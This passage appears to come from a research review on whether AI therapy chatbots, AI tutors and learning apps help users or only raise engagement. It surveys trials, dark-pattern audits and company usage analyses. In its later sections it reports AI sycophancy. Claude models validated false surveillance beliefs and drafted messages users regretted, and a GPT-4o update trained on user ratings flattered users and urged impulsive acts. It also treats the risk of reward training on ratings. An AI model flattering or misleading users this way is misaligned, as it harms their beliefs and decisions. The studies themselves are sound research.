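The pattern is not entirely consistent. *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* describes a four-week trial with 83 students in which a chatbot clearly outperformed self-help reading for both depression and anxiety. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports no advantage for the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for therapy on the British health service. Depression scores changed by 2.6 points both with and without it. Only 76 patients took part, and the researchers lost touch with 30 of them, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

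Benefits also seem to fade. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, a meta-analysis mostly of chatbots from before generative AI, estimates a short-term effect of 0.29 standard deviations for both depression and anxiety. At longer follow-up, the effect on depression was about half as large, and there was no detectable effect on anxiety.

### The argument that unused treatment helps nobody

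Defenders of engaging design point to the shortage of care. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Many of these people will have to treat themselves, and people often abandon self-help programs. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a review in which a median of 56% of users completed even a minimum amount of an online treatment. In ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy, patients who do more of their homework between sessions tend to improve more. Defenders conclude that a chatbot that gets people to do the exercises should help them, and that a company that makes its chatbot dull on principle would be withholding treatment.

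People can't benefit from an app they never open. Waiting-list trials are also more relevant than critics allow, because for someone with no prospect of a therapist, the realistic alternative to Therabot may well be nothing. But a cheap workbook is another alternative. In the Limbic trial, people who spent an average of 16 minutes on a workbook improved as much as those who spent an hour with the chatbot.

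The argument also depends on more use bringing more benefit, and the randomised evidence for that is poor. McFadyen and colleagues raised use without improving symptoms. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 62% of people finished their nine conversations with ChatGPT and only 39% finished their sessions with ChatMind, yet the two groups did about equally well. These completion rates are only roughly comparable, because the researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through the app but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm theirs. In the Kai trial, students who used the chatbot more also improved more, but nobody assigned them to use it more.

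Developers disagree about whether more or less use of a chatbot is better. The generative Woebot had about a fifth fewer exchanges with users than the scripted version, and users said it had understood their problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may have been more efficient, citing research on human therapy for depression in which the number of sessions was unrelated to how well treatment worked. McFadyen and colleagues, however, count extra minutes of use as a success. Both interpretations are reasonable for their product, but if a company can call either more or less use an improvement, it needs another measure of whether patients are getting better.

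There may be a minimum amount of use below which treatment does nothing and above which more adds little. Therabot users averaged six hours of use, about six times as much as Limbic Care users, and Therabot had clear effects compared with a waiting list. However, the two trials differed in their patients, prompts and comparison groups, so they can't show where such a threshold lies. Use also varied widely between individuals, with Therabot users sending from one message to 1,557, according to The Mental Elf, a blog that reviews mental health research.

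McFadyen and colleagues also defend engagement by arguing that patients who keep using an app while they wait for therapy may be less likely to drop out of care, and that the software might detect a crisis from what they write. These benefits are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

### The working alliance

Therapists have long wanted patients to feel attached to treatment. They call the cooperation between patient and therapist the working alliance, which consists of a bond of trust and liking, and agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks meant to achieve them. Stoeten, de Haan and colleagues (2022) note in *Therapeutic Alliance in Web-Based Treatment for Eating Disorders* that a stronger alliance in face-to-face therapy for eating disorders predicts larger falls in symptoms and a better chance of finishing treatment.

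Researchers usually measure the therapeutic alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, on which patients rate statements about how the therapist treats them and whether the two agree on what to work on. For a chatbot, researchers replace the therapist's name with the product's. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, gave the questionnaire to 1,205 users who had installed Wysa within the previous five days. The average score was 3.64 out of 5 overall and 3.98 for the bond alone. Therabot's average was 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues describe as similar to that in ordinary outpatient therapy.

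The comparison with human therapists makes the apps look better than they are. A patient and a therapist can build a bond over months of difficult work, whereas Wysa users had used the app for less than a week. People who dislike an app also tend to delete it before anyone surveys them, and only 226 of the Wysa users answered again three days later. In the Woebot trial, both versions had a bond score of 3.9 at the end, although one misunderstood users far more often. The score seems to depend heavily on a friendly manner, which a company can supply without treating anybody. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier chatbots made people feel much better understood but had no detectable effect on their emotional health.

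A chatbot's warmth can help treat people or keep them using it, as with the woman who was afraid of telephone calls. In the main Kai paper, students who reported a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more and improved more, so a clinician and a marketing manager would each have reason to strengthen that alliance. Improvement could also have strengthened the alliance, since people who are getting better may credit the chatbot and warm to it.

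The Star reports that several people told Therabot they loved it. Its developers had trained it to acknowledge such statements and then ask what made the person feel that way. Psychoanalysts similarly use a patient's feelings about them as material for treatment. A companion app could instead say it loved the person back, which would probably prolong the conversation. Heinz and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing companion chatbots as potentially very engaging but neither trained nor evaluated for treating clinical symptoms (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

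*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the generative therapy chatbot Ash, suggests that therapeutic alliance and recovery may respond to different kinds of use. More active days, more sessions, more messages and longer sessions all predicted a stronger alliance after four weeks, while better daily functioning was mainly associated with consistent use. A company that lengthened sessions might therefore raise alliance scores without improving users' daily functioning. This is a hypothesis to test in a trial, because the study had no control group and included too few of the people who gave up early. The researchers argue that developers can optimise therapy chatbots for how people function away from the app instead of for engagement.

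In the second Kai paper, students with high loneliness used the chatbot about twice as much as those with low loneliness. They also improved more, and their greater use statistically accounted for the extra fall in anxiety. For a clinician, this means that the chatbot reached the people who needed it, but a company could use the same result to identify the customers who would be easiest to keep.

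### Telling treatment from retention

One sign is whether the product is designed for people to finish using it. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a scripted chatbot that delivers a single session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Its designers have little reason to make users feel guilty about leaving. Most therapy chatbots can be used indefinitely, which suits people with recurring problems but leaves the company to decide whether to tell a recovered patient that she can stop.

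Another question is whether symptoms improve with use. Of the seven trials described here in detail (the six in the table and the British trial of Wysa), only those of Limbic Care and Kai linked each person's use to their improvement, and neither assigned the amount of use at random. In the 2017 Woebot trial, the researchers kept usage data separate from participants' questionnaires to protect privacy, so they could not examine the link.

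Harm and dependence need separate measures. At least five of the seven trials recorded adverse events or safety incidents, but none lists emotional dependence among its outcomes. Scales for it exist, and Fang and colleagues used one in their month-long trial of ChatGPT. None of the seven trials lists whether people used the chatbot less once they had recovered, either. The Limbic question about seeing a human therapist comes closest, but it measured only what people expected to do.

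It would be useful to know how much people use a chatbot after they recover, but total minutes don't show this. Average weekly time on Limbic Care fell by three-quarters over the six weeks. Some people may have used it less because they had got what they needed and others because they had lost interest, and the average doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers could do so by comparing use among people whose scores had dropped into the healthy range with use among people who were still unwell. Continued use after recovery would not prove dependence, though, because someone who has been depressed three times may be wise to check in every month.

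Researchers could learn more from a randomised trial that takes people who have recovered with a chatbot and assigns half to a version that closes the course and says goodbye, and half to one that keeps inviting them back. They would follow both groups for six months, recording relapses, distress about stopping and time spent with other people. The invitations would count as part of the treatment if they prevented relapses, but as a retention feature if they only raised the number of active users.

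## Experiments on learning platforms: engagement and learning

Extra use of a therapy app brought no extra improvement in the Limbic Care trial, but use and benefit can rise together on learning apps. *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember more* (Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of choosing questions on a German app for the written driving test. Learners who got questions from the researchers' algorithm forgot less than those who got random ones, and were about 50% more likely to return within four to seven days.

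### An algorithm that chooses what to review

The algorithm, called Select, estimates how likely a learner is to remember each answer:

chance of remembering = e^(−n × d)

Here d is the number of days since she last reviewed the question, and n is its forgetting rate. The researchers set a starting rate for each question from earlier users' records. Each right answer lowers the rate by a fixed percentage, and each wrong answer raises it. Select includes a question in her next session with a probability proportional to the chance that she has forgotten the answer. After a week, she has a 50% chance of remembering the answer to a question with a forgetting rate of 0.1 a day, and an 87% chance if the rate is 0.02. Select is therefore nearly four times as likely to pick the question with the higher rate.

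Between December 2019 and July 2020, the researchers randomly assigned new adult users to Select, to random questions, or to the app's existing rule of showing easier questions first. They measured forgetting by whether a learner got a question right at the last review and how long it had been since the review before. They compared learners who had reviewed a question equally often over about the same period, so that more studying would not explain a difference between the groups. The median forgetting rate with Select was 48% lower than with random questions, which means people remember an answer 92% longer, and 40% lower than with easier questions first, which means they remember it 67% longer.

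Learners who got easier questions first were 46.7% more likely to return than learners who got random ones, and learners in the Select group were 50.6% more likely. A company that looked only at return visits would have had little reason to switch from the easier-first rule to Select, even though people forgot much faster under the easier-first rule.

The forgetting results exclude 32,445 learners who used the app for less than two days. The Select group lost a slightly larger share this way, partly because early versions of the algorithm crashed, so the people who remained may have been keener. The formula also gives a lower forgetting rate for the same answer after a longer gap, which may favour a schedule that spaces reviews further apart. The researchers measured recall inside the app, not whether learners passed the driving test.

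### When more use means more learning

*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied schools in India that increased pupils' use of Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, without making it more tempting. The schools set aside weekly time for it, and staff supervised the pupils. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, or about 21 extra hours over 31 weeks, and maths achievement rose by almost half a standard deviation. Staff also coordinated the exercises with teachers and monitored progress, so the extra practice may not account for the whole gain.

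Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more personalised method on 770 high-school students in Taipei during a five-month programming course. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty for the others. It estimated how much each student knew and how fast she was learning, using signs such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of her questions to the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave her the first problem from the best sequence.

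Students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices. The gain was 0.22 among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some programming. Students with and without the algorithm completed about the same number of problems, but extra time and attempts statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the extra time and attempts caused the gain, since nobody assigned students to spend longer, and students may persist because they are learning well.

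The Taipei algorithm and Select were both designed to increase people's knowledge, and use rose as a by-product. An algorithm designed to increase time on the platform could use the same data to keep giving students problems they enjoy and can already solve.

The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) summarises a trial by Kestin and colleagues with 194 physics undergraduates, in which students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. If the tutor had been judged by minutes of use, this result would have counted as a failure.

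Too little use is also a problem, as defenders of engaging design argue. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Almost every student tried it, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that access alone won't get students to use such a tutor, and that schools will have to make sure they do.

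### Contests, targets and streaks

An app can also reward people for practising, with books or badges. Psychologists have found that a prize can reduce a child's own interest in an activity, so that she does less of it once the prize is gone. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, tested for this effect on Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn to read English. They randomly assigned 138 schools, with 9,337 pupils, to a reading contest or to the ordinary app. In the contest, a leaderboard ranked children by the number of stories they completed, and the top 1,000 won six books each.

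During the contest, children in the contest schools completed 3.1 stories on average, compared with 2.1 in the other schools. In the 12 weeks afterwards, with no prize on offer, they completed 0.70 stories on average, compared with 0.40 in the other schools, so the prize evidently did not put children off the app. The lasting effect is small, though, because the 75% rise amounts to about one extra story for every three children. Twelve weeks after the contest, 20.3% of the contest group were still using the app, compared with 19.0% of the others.

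The contest schools also got extra notifications, and their pupils' parents got WhatsApp messages, so some of the effect may come from reminders. More importantly, the main outcomes all measured use. A child trying to climb the leaderboard could rush through short stories and take in little, so the researchers would have had to test the children's reading to find out whether the contest helped.

Users can also meet an app's target more often without lasting gains in learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), some people practising maths had to get three questions right in a row. They reached that target more often, but the rule alone did not improve their results on a later test. Combining the rule with an AI tutor that intervened after mistakes produced the best test results, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

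The Indian result is a poor guide to the effects of streaks, because the contest ended on a known date and offered something to gain, while a streak has no end and threatens a loss that grows every day. Duolingo's published reminder experiment did not measure learning. A more informative experiment would hide the streak counter from a random half of new learners, then test everyone's Spanish six months later, including those who had quit. It would also need to ask how people felt about the days they missed.

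### Testing students without the tutor

A student with a chatbot can hand in good work that she does not understand, so researchers have to take the chatbot away to measure what she has learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school this way. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Some had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints but never the full answer.

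Compared with students who had only books, GPT Base users scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam. GPT Tutor users scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. A developer who looked only at practice scores would have judged both tutors very successful.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why GPT Base did harm. Students using GPT Base most often asked it for the answer or repeated the question. It answered correctly only about half the time, and its mistakes lowered practice scores. But in the exam, students did no worse on problems where its reasoning had usually been wrong than on other problems. Faulty reasoning should have misled students who studied the explanations, so they had probably just copied the answers. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages and spent 13% longer with it, so in this comparison the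 more engaging chatbot was also the better one.

Other trials are more favourable to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT, and they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, though this result is less certain statistically (p = 0.068). Some students admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding them roughly halves the immediate gain.

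How students used ChatGPT probably matters. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays, but they had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. They were 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and they chose to work that way. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor, for example by having it withhold answers. Test scores rose in four. Across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, they calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so the Turkish result is not typical.

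In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for problems about fences and compared four kinds of help after each attempt: the correct answer, a standard explanation, an AI explanation of the person's own mistake, or an AI tutor that asked questions to guide them towards the answer. People with the AI tutor corrected 64% of their errors and later scored 9 percentage points higher on similar problems than people who had read explanations. They did no better on problems that went beyond what they had practised. Their sessions took 13 minutes, compared with about seven for the others, and no group used the extra time to practise more problems. Personalised explanations of a person's own mistake worked no better than standard ones.

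*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested an AI maths tutor on 165 pupils in Britain. After help from the AI, pupils got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after fixed hints. The developers ran the trial themselves. Human tutors checked every message before the AI sent it, so the trial does not show how the AI would do alone.

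Even a test that students take without the tool can mislead if it comes too early. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared two AI tutors for programming students. Students whose tutor made them reflect did worse on their tasks at first, but by the third session they were learning more than students whose tutor helped them write better prompts. An A/B test that stopped after one session would have favoured the tutor that helped with prompts.

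### Felt and actual learning

In three of these trials, researchers also asked students how much they had learned or how well they had done. The figures for the Turkish school are marks out of 100, calculated by adding the estimated effects to the average of the group with books.

| Comparison | With the tool | Without the tool | Students' own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base or books | 42, against 28 | 27, against 32 | No detectable difference |
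| GPT Tutor or books | 64, against 28 | 32 in both groups | Thought they did better in the exam |
| ChatGPT allowed or banned | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | 63.5%, against 56.3%; a week later, 53.9% against 50.0% | Rated their knowledge the same |
| Questioning tutor or explanations | Corrected 64% of errors | 9 percentage points higher on similar problems | Felt better prepared, by 0.52 standard deviations |

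GPT Base users learned less and did not notice. GPT Tutor users thought they had benefited, but their exam scores showed no gain. Students in both groups were also willing to give up more minutes of a 30-minute exam for access to GPT than students with books were. The American undergraduates instead underestimated their gains, since ChatGPT raised their scores but did not make them feel more knowledgeable.

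Contractor and Reyes asked the students without ChatGPT how much it would have raised their scores in the second test. The students guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was much closer. A student choosing a study app for the first time may therefore expect far too much of it.

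*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that the features students rate highly may be the ones that teach least, because smooth explanations feel like understanding. The trials support the weaker claim that students' impressions are unreliable, though not consistently wrong. In the experiment with fence problems, people felt best prepared by the tutor that taught them most. A developer relying on the Turkish students' impressions would have correctly preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but would have wrongly judged GPT Tutor better than a textbook.

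Students often can't tell at the time whether a tutor has taught them something or only made them feel that it has, so training a tutor on their ratings could reward it for producing that feeling without teaching them. None of these trials trained a tutor on students' ratings, so they don't show how much such training would encourage this.

### Praise, flattery and detected emotion

Few experiments seem to have tested flattering tutors. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues that developers should test AI tutors for sycophancy, but it does not establish how much flattery affects learning. None of the tutor trials above varied the amount of praise or tested a tutor that responds to a student's detected emotions.

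However, at least two of them included praise. The questioning tutor told one person who had just given a wrong equation, "You're off to a great start", and later, "fantastic job!" GPT Tutor was instructed to be encouraging and to let students know they could solve the problem, while GPT Base was not. Both encouraging tutors made people feel that they had done or learned more. The encouragement may not have caused this, since GPT Tutor's users had also just seen their practice scores more than double. Researchers could easily test this by running the same questioning tutor with and without compliments.

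In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had one session with what they believed was a human tutor and another with what they believed was an AI, although the same person wrote the feedback both times. Believing that the tutor was human could make students feel connected and work harder, but it could also make them afraid of making mistakes or asking too many questions. A tutoring app that imitated human concern well enough might produce some of that pressure along with the motivation, but the experiment did not test this because the concern came from a real person.

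### Why harm to learning need not be manipulation

GPT Base left students worse off without their realising it, but this does not show that it manipulated them. It gave students the answers they asked for. The researchers had told it to act as a tutor and follow students' instructions, and had not trained it to keep them using it. A student who copies a friend's homework also learns less than he thinks, but nobody would say that the friend manipulated him by sharing it.

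Of the four properties that Carroll and colleagues separate, the trial gives good evidence of harm. It also shows that students misjudged the result. This is related to covertness but not the same, because the students knew that the chatbot was giving them answers and failed to notice only the harm. The trial gives no evidence of an incentive to influence students or of behaviour that served one.

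The verdict could change if a homework company finds in an A/B test that pupils who get complete answers come back more often but do worse on quizzes they take without help, and keeps the complete answers because of the return visits. On Klenk's account this may already be manipulation, because the company has chosen its method without caring whether pupils can see any reason to use it. On Susser and colleagues' account, it also matters whether the company hid its strategy and exploited a weakness, such as the tendency to mistake an easy session for a productive one. If the app then displays "You have mastered quadratic equations" based on work the chatbot did, the company is trying to give pupils a false belief, so Noggle's account applies too.

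To establish this, an investigator would need the company's test results and the measure it used to choose between versions. Researchers could test how much the pupils' mistake matters by showing a random half of them their assisted and unassisted scores side by side. If those pupils then asked for fewer answers, the false impression had been sustaining their use. If they carried on as before, they may have just wanted to finish their homework.

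## Audits and usage records of products in use

Companies rarely publish the test results that would show why a homework app gives complete answers. Outsiders can still audit a product by using it and recording what it does, as De Freitas and colleagues did to study how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Companies can also analyse their own usage records, such as conversations and ratings, and a few have published the results.

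Audits and usage records show how common a practice is in products in use, but much less about its cause or effect. An auditor who finds a crying cartoon character in a reading app can't tell whether staff drew it to bring children back, or whether any child felt guilty. A company that finds many lonely people among its heaviest users can't tell from its records whether the product made them lonely.

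The result also depends on whether analysts count users or messages. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 50 messages in one week, and one person says in a single message that she can't live without the chatbot. That is 1% of users but 0.02% of messages.

### Children's apps and learning apps

Auditors of children's apps look for deceptive patterns, also called dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards what benefits the company at the users' expense. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and the University of Wollongong examined 20 popular apps for children aged 5 to 8 (QUT, 2026). They found at least one deceptive pattern in 15 of the apps and as many as six in some. Free apps had more, but paid apps often had them too.

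In *From playful to manipulative*, O'Donnell, Klarkowski and colleagues (2026) sorted the patterns using an existing classification and found that three types were the most common. Interface interference makes one choice stand out, for example by having a cute character point to the paid content. Sneaking disguises or hides something, such as an advertisement that looks like part of the game. Forced action makes the child do something unwanted, such as watching an advertisement, before play can continue.

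The researchers chose playful apps in general, so 15 in 20 is not a rate for learning apps. Even if they had picked the 20 apps at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 53% and 89%. Many of the patterns were also there to sell things rather than to keep a child playing.

In an earlier American study, published in 2022, Jenny Radesky and colleagues looked at the apps that 160 children aged three to five used. Mostafavi reports in *Design tricks commonly used to monetize young children's app use* that four in five of these apps had manipulative designs, and that nearly every child had at least one such app among their favourites. In one app, a character cried if the child ignored a prompt to sign up for a free trial. In another, a character shouted "save me!" beside a fake countdown when the game paused. A four-year-old may believe that the character is in trouble,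 so even Susser and colleagues could call these designs manipulative.

Children whose parents had less education were more likely to use apps with these designs. Price may be part of the reason, since the Australian audit found more deceptive patterns in free apps. The 2022 sample included at least one educational product, the early-learning app Noggin. Radesky had once been a paid adviser to Noggin, so research assistants assessed it without her. However, the four-in-five figure covers whatever apps the children used, including games. The two studies also don't show whether apps improved between 2022 and 2026, because they differ in the children's ages, the choice of apps and the designs counted.

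Castro and Valença (2025), in *Teaching or Manipulating?*, examined the images and interactive features of the educational app Duolingo with children's rights in mind. They found fair practices, such as a clear interface, and manipulative ones, such as emotionally charged pictures and excessive notifications. "Excessive" is the researchers' own judgement, but Duolingo's experiment, in which use rose after the company cut certain messages, gives it some support.

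Kuo, Zhao and Scott (2026), in *The Evil Bird and the Right to Disconnect*, studied "exit dark patterns", which make it mentally or emotionally harder to stop using an app. They interviewed parent-child pairs in North America online about their daily use of Duolingo, but did not audit the app. They describe "goal drift", in which a child who started out wanting to learn a language ends up trying to maintain a number, and "gamified obligation", the guilt or disappointment that comes with leaving. Interviews can show that these effects occur in some families, but not how often.

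Goal drift would be hard to spot in the usual engagement figures, because a child who does one easy lesson to save a streak counts as an active user. Duolingo could check more detailed records to see whether children increasingly chose short lessons on words they already knew as their streaks grew. That would be a sign of drift, but it could also mean that the children were busy, so the company would need to compare them with similar children who couldn't see a streak.

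### How OpenAI measured emotional use

Chatbot companies have records of users' conversations, but there are too many to read, and many are private. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to classify more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. The study accompanied the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial.

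The model first assessed whether a conversation suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problems with self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. If it did, the model answered up to 20 narrower questions, such as whether the user expressed affection or sought support, and whether ChatGPT called her "honey" or asked personal questions.

The researchers concentrated on voice conversations. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. "Power users", people who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the advanced voice mode, showed more emotional signs of every kind than a random sample of voice users.

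Even among power users, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. The researchers looked at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. The typical user showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of conversations or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average would not show this pattern. If 5% of users showed a sign in 60% of their conversations and everyone else showed it in 1%, the average would be about 4%, which is not close to the rate in either group.

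The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most and rose for a small minority. This is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT generally made its heavy users more attached to it. The minority may have been growing dependent, but the records can't show whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives was the cause.

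About 400 people had both answered a survey and held enough conversations in English for their answers to be used to check the classifier. Those who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey also showed more affection and sought more support when talking to it. This makes the classifier more believable, although people chose whether to answer the survey.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, in response to the findings, the safety researchers wanted to prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed, and OpenAI did not pursue the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

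### Estimates of emotional reliance

Phang and colleagues counted emotional signs, most of which are harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used a narrower definition, closer to harm, and looked for signs that someone was attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so this would be roughly 1.2 million people.

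OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. For example, if 1,000 people in every million were overattached, and the classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The company would estimate a rate of 0.19% when the true rate was 0.10%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be overattached. If the classifier missed more cases, the estimate could instead be too low.

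In the same post, OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5, then the default model, cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. On deliberately difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These results measure the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI doesn't report whether users became less attached. It added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

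### What Anthropic and Microsoft found

Anthropic has published several comparable analyses of Claude, its general-purpose chatbot. One of them, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), found that 2.9% of conversations were driven by emotional or psychological needs, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Claude is not designed for companionship and discourages romantic roleplay, so usage of companion apps would be very different.

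Anthropic's figure of 2.9% is a share of conversations, while the British survey measured the share of adults who had used AI for company or emotional support over a year, which was a third. Both figures can be correct, because someone who asks for help with spreadsheets 50 times in a year and with a divorce once belongs to that third, but only one of their 51 conversations is emotional.

People's messages also became slightly more positive during these conversations, which Anthropic finds reassuring. But people tend to describe a problem first and then discuss it more neutrally, as Anthropic points out, so some of the improvement may reflect only that usual order.

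Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of the sampled users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations where users sought such advice, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

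Anthropic used the patterns it found to write practice scenarios for its next models. In tests on real conversations that had already gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the drop came from the new scenarios, because other things changed too. Still, the work shows that a company can use records of where people press for approval to make a chatbot firmer, although it could also use them to make the chatbot more pleasing.

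Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) analysed summaries of 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot and found a clear rise in requests for personal advice. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) reports the Microsoft researchers' suggestion that a version for phones might put empathy, brevity and personal guidance first. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah's *Health Check*, a follow-up on conversations in January 2026, notes that health was the most common topic on phones. A kinder chatbot may well leave worried users better off, but a company couldn't establish that from topic counts or from return visits after the change.

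### When users ask for the distortion

The most detailed of these studies is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The researchers call this likelihood "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

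Severe cases were rare, with a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of one in 2,100 for distorted moral judgement and one in 6,000 for distorted action. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In some of the worst cases, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that this was "CONFIRMED". In others, it repeatedly wrote messages for people to send to a partner, and some people later regretted sending them.

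The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so many cases rated "severe" may have been moderate. A Claude model also rated Claude's replies, and both may miss the same problems.

| Who counted | What they counted | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% of conversations |
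| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe attachment | About 0.08% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% of conversations |

Because the units and definitions differ, these figures can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more attached than Claude's.

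In its summary, Anthropic stresses that people were not passively manipulated, since they asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and Claude provided them. This fairly describes someone who wants a text message written, but it is less convincing for someone who asks "am I crazy?" and presumably wants to know the answer. If a model has learned to agree with such people because they like it, its reply doesn't become honest advice just because they asked for it.

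Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users gave worse ratings when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but they still gave good ratings when they had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. A company can therefore use ratings to find messages that users regret sending, but not to find false beliefs that users still hold.

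This is the closest thing to field evidence for the simulated therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a minority of users rewarded harmful validation. It is still only a correlation, because people rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

The researchers therefore tested a model that predicts ratings for use in training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited bad replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model's scores to choose among them. This did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. So a carefully built reward may avoid the bias in raw ratings without correcting the behaviour. However, the prompts were artificial, and the researchers tested only one such model.

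### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added raw user ratings to the reward used to train an update to GPT-4o, which it released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After seeing this behaviour, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

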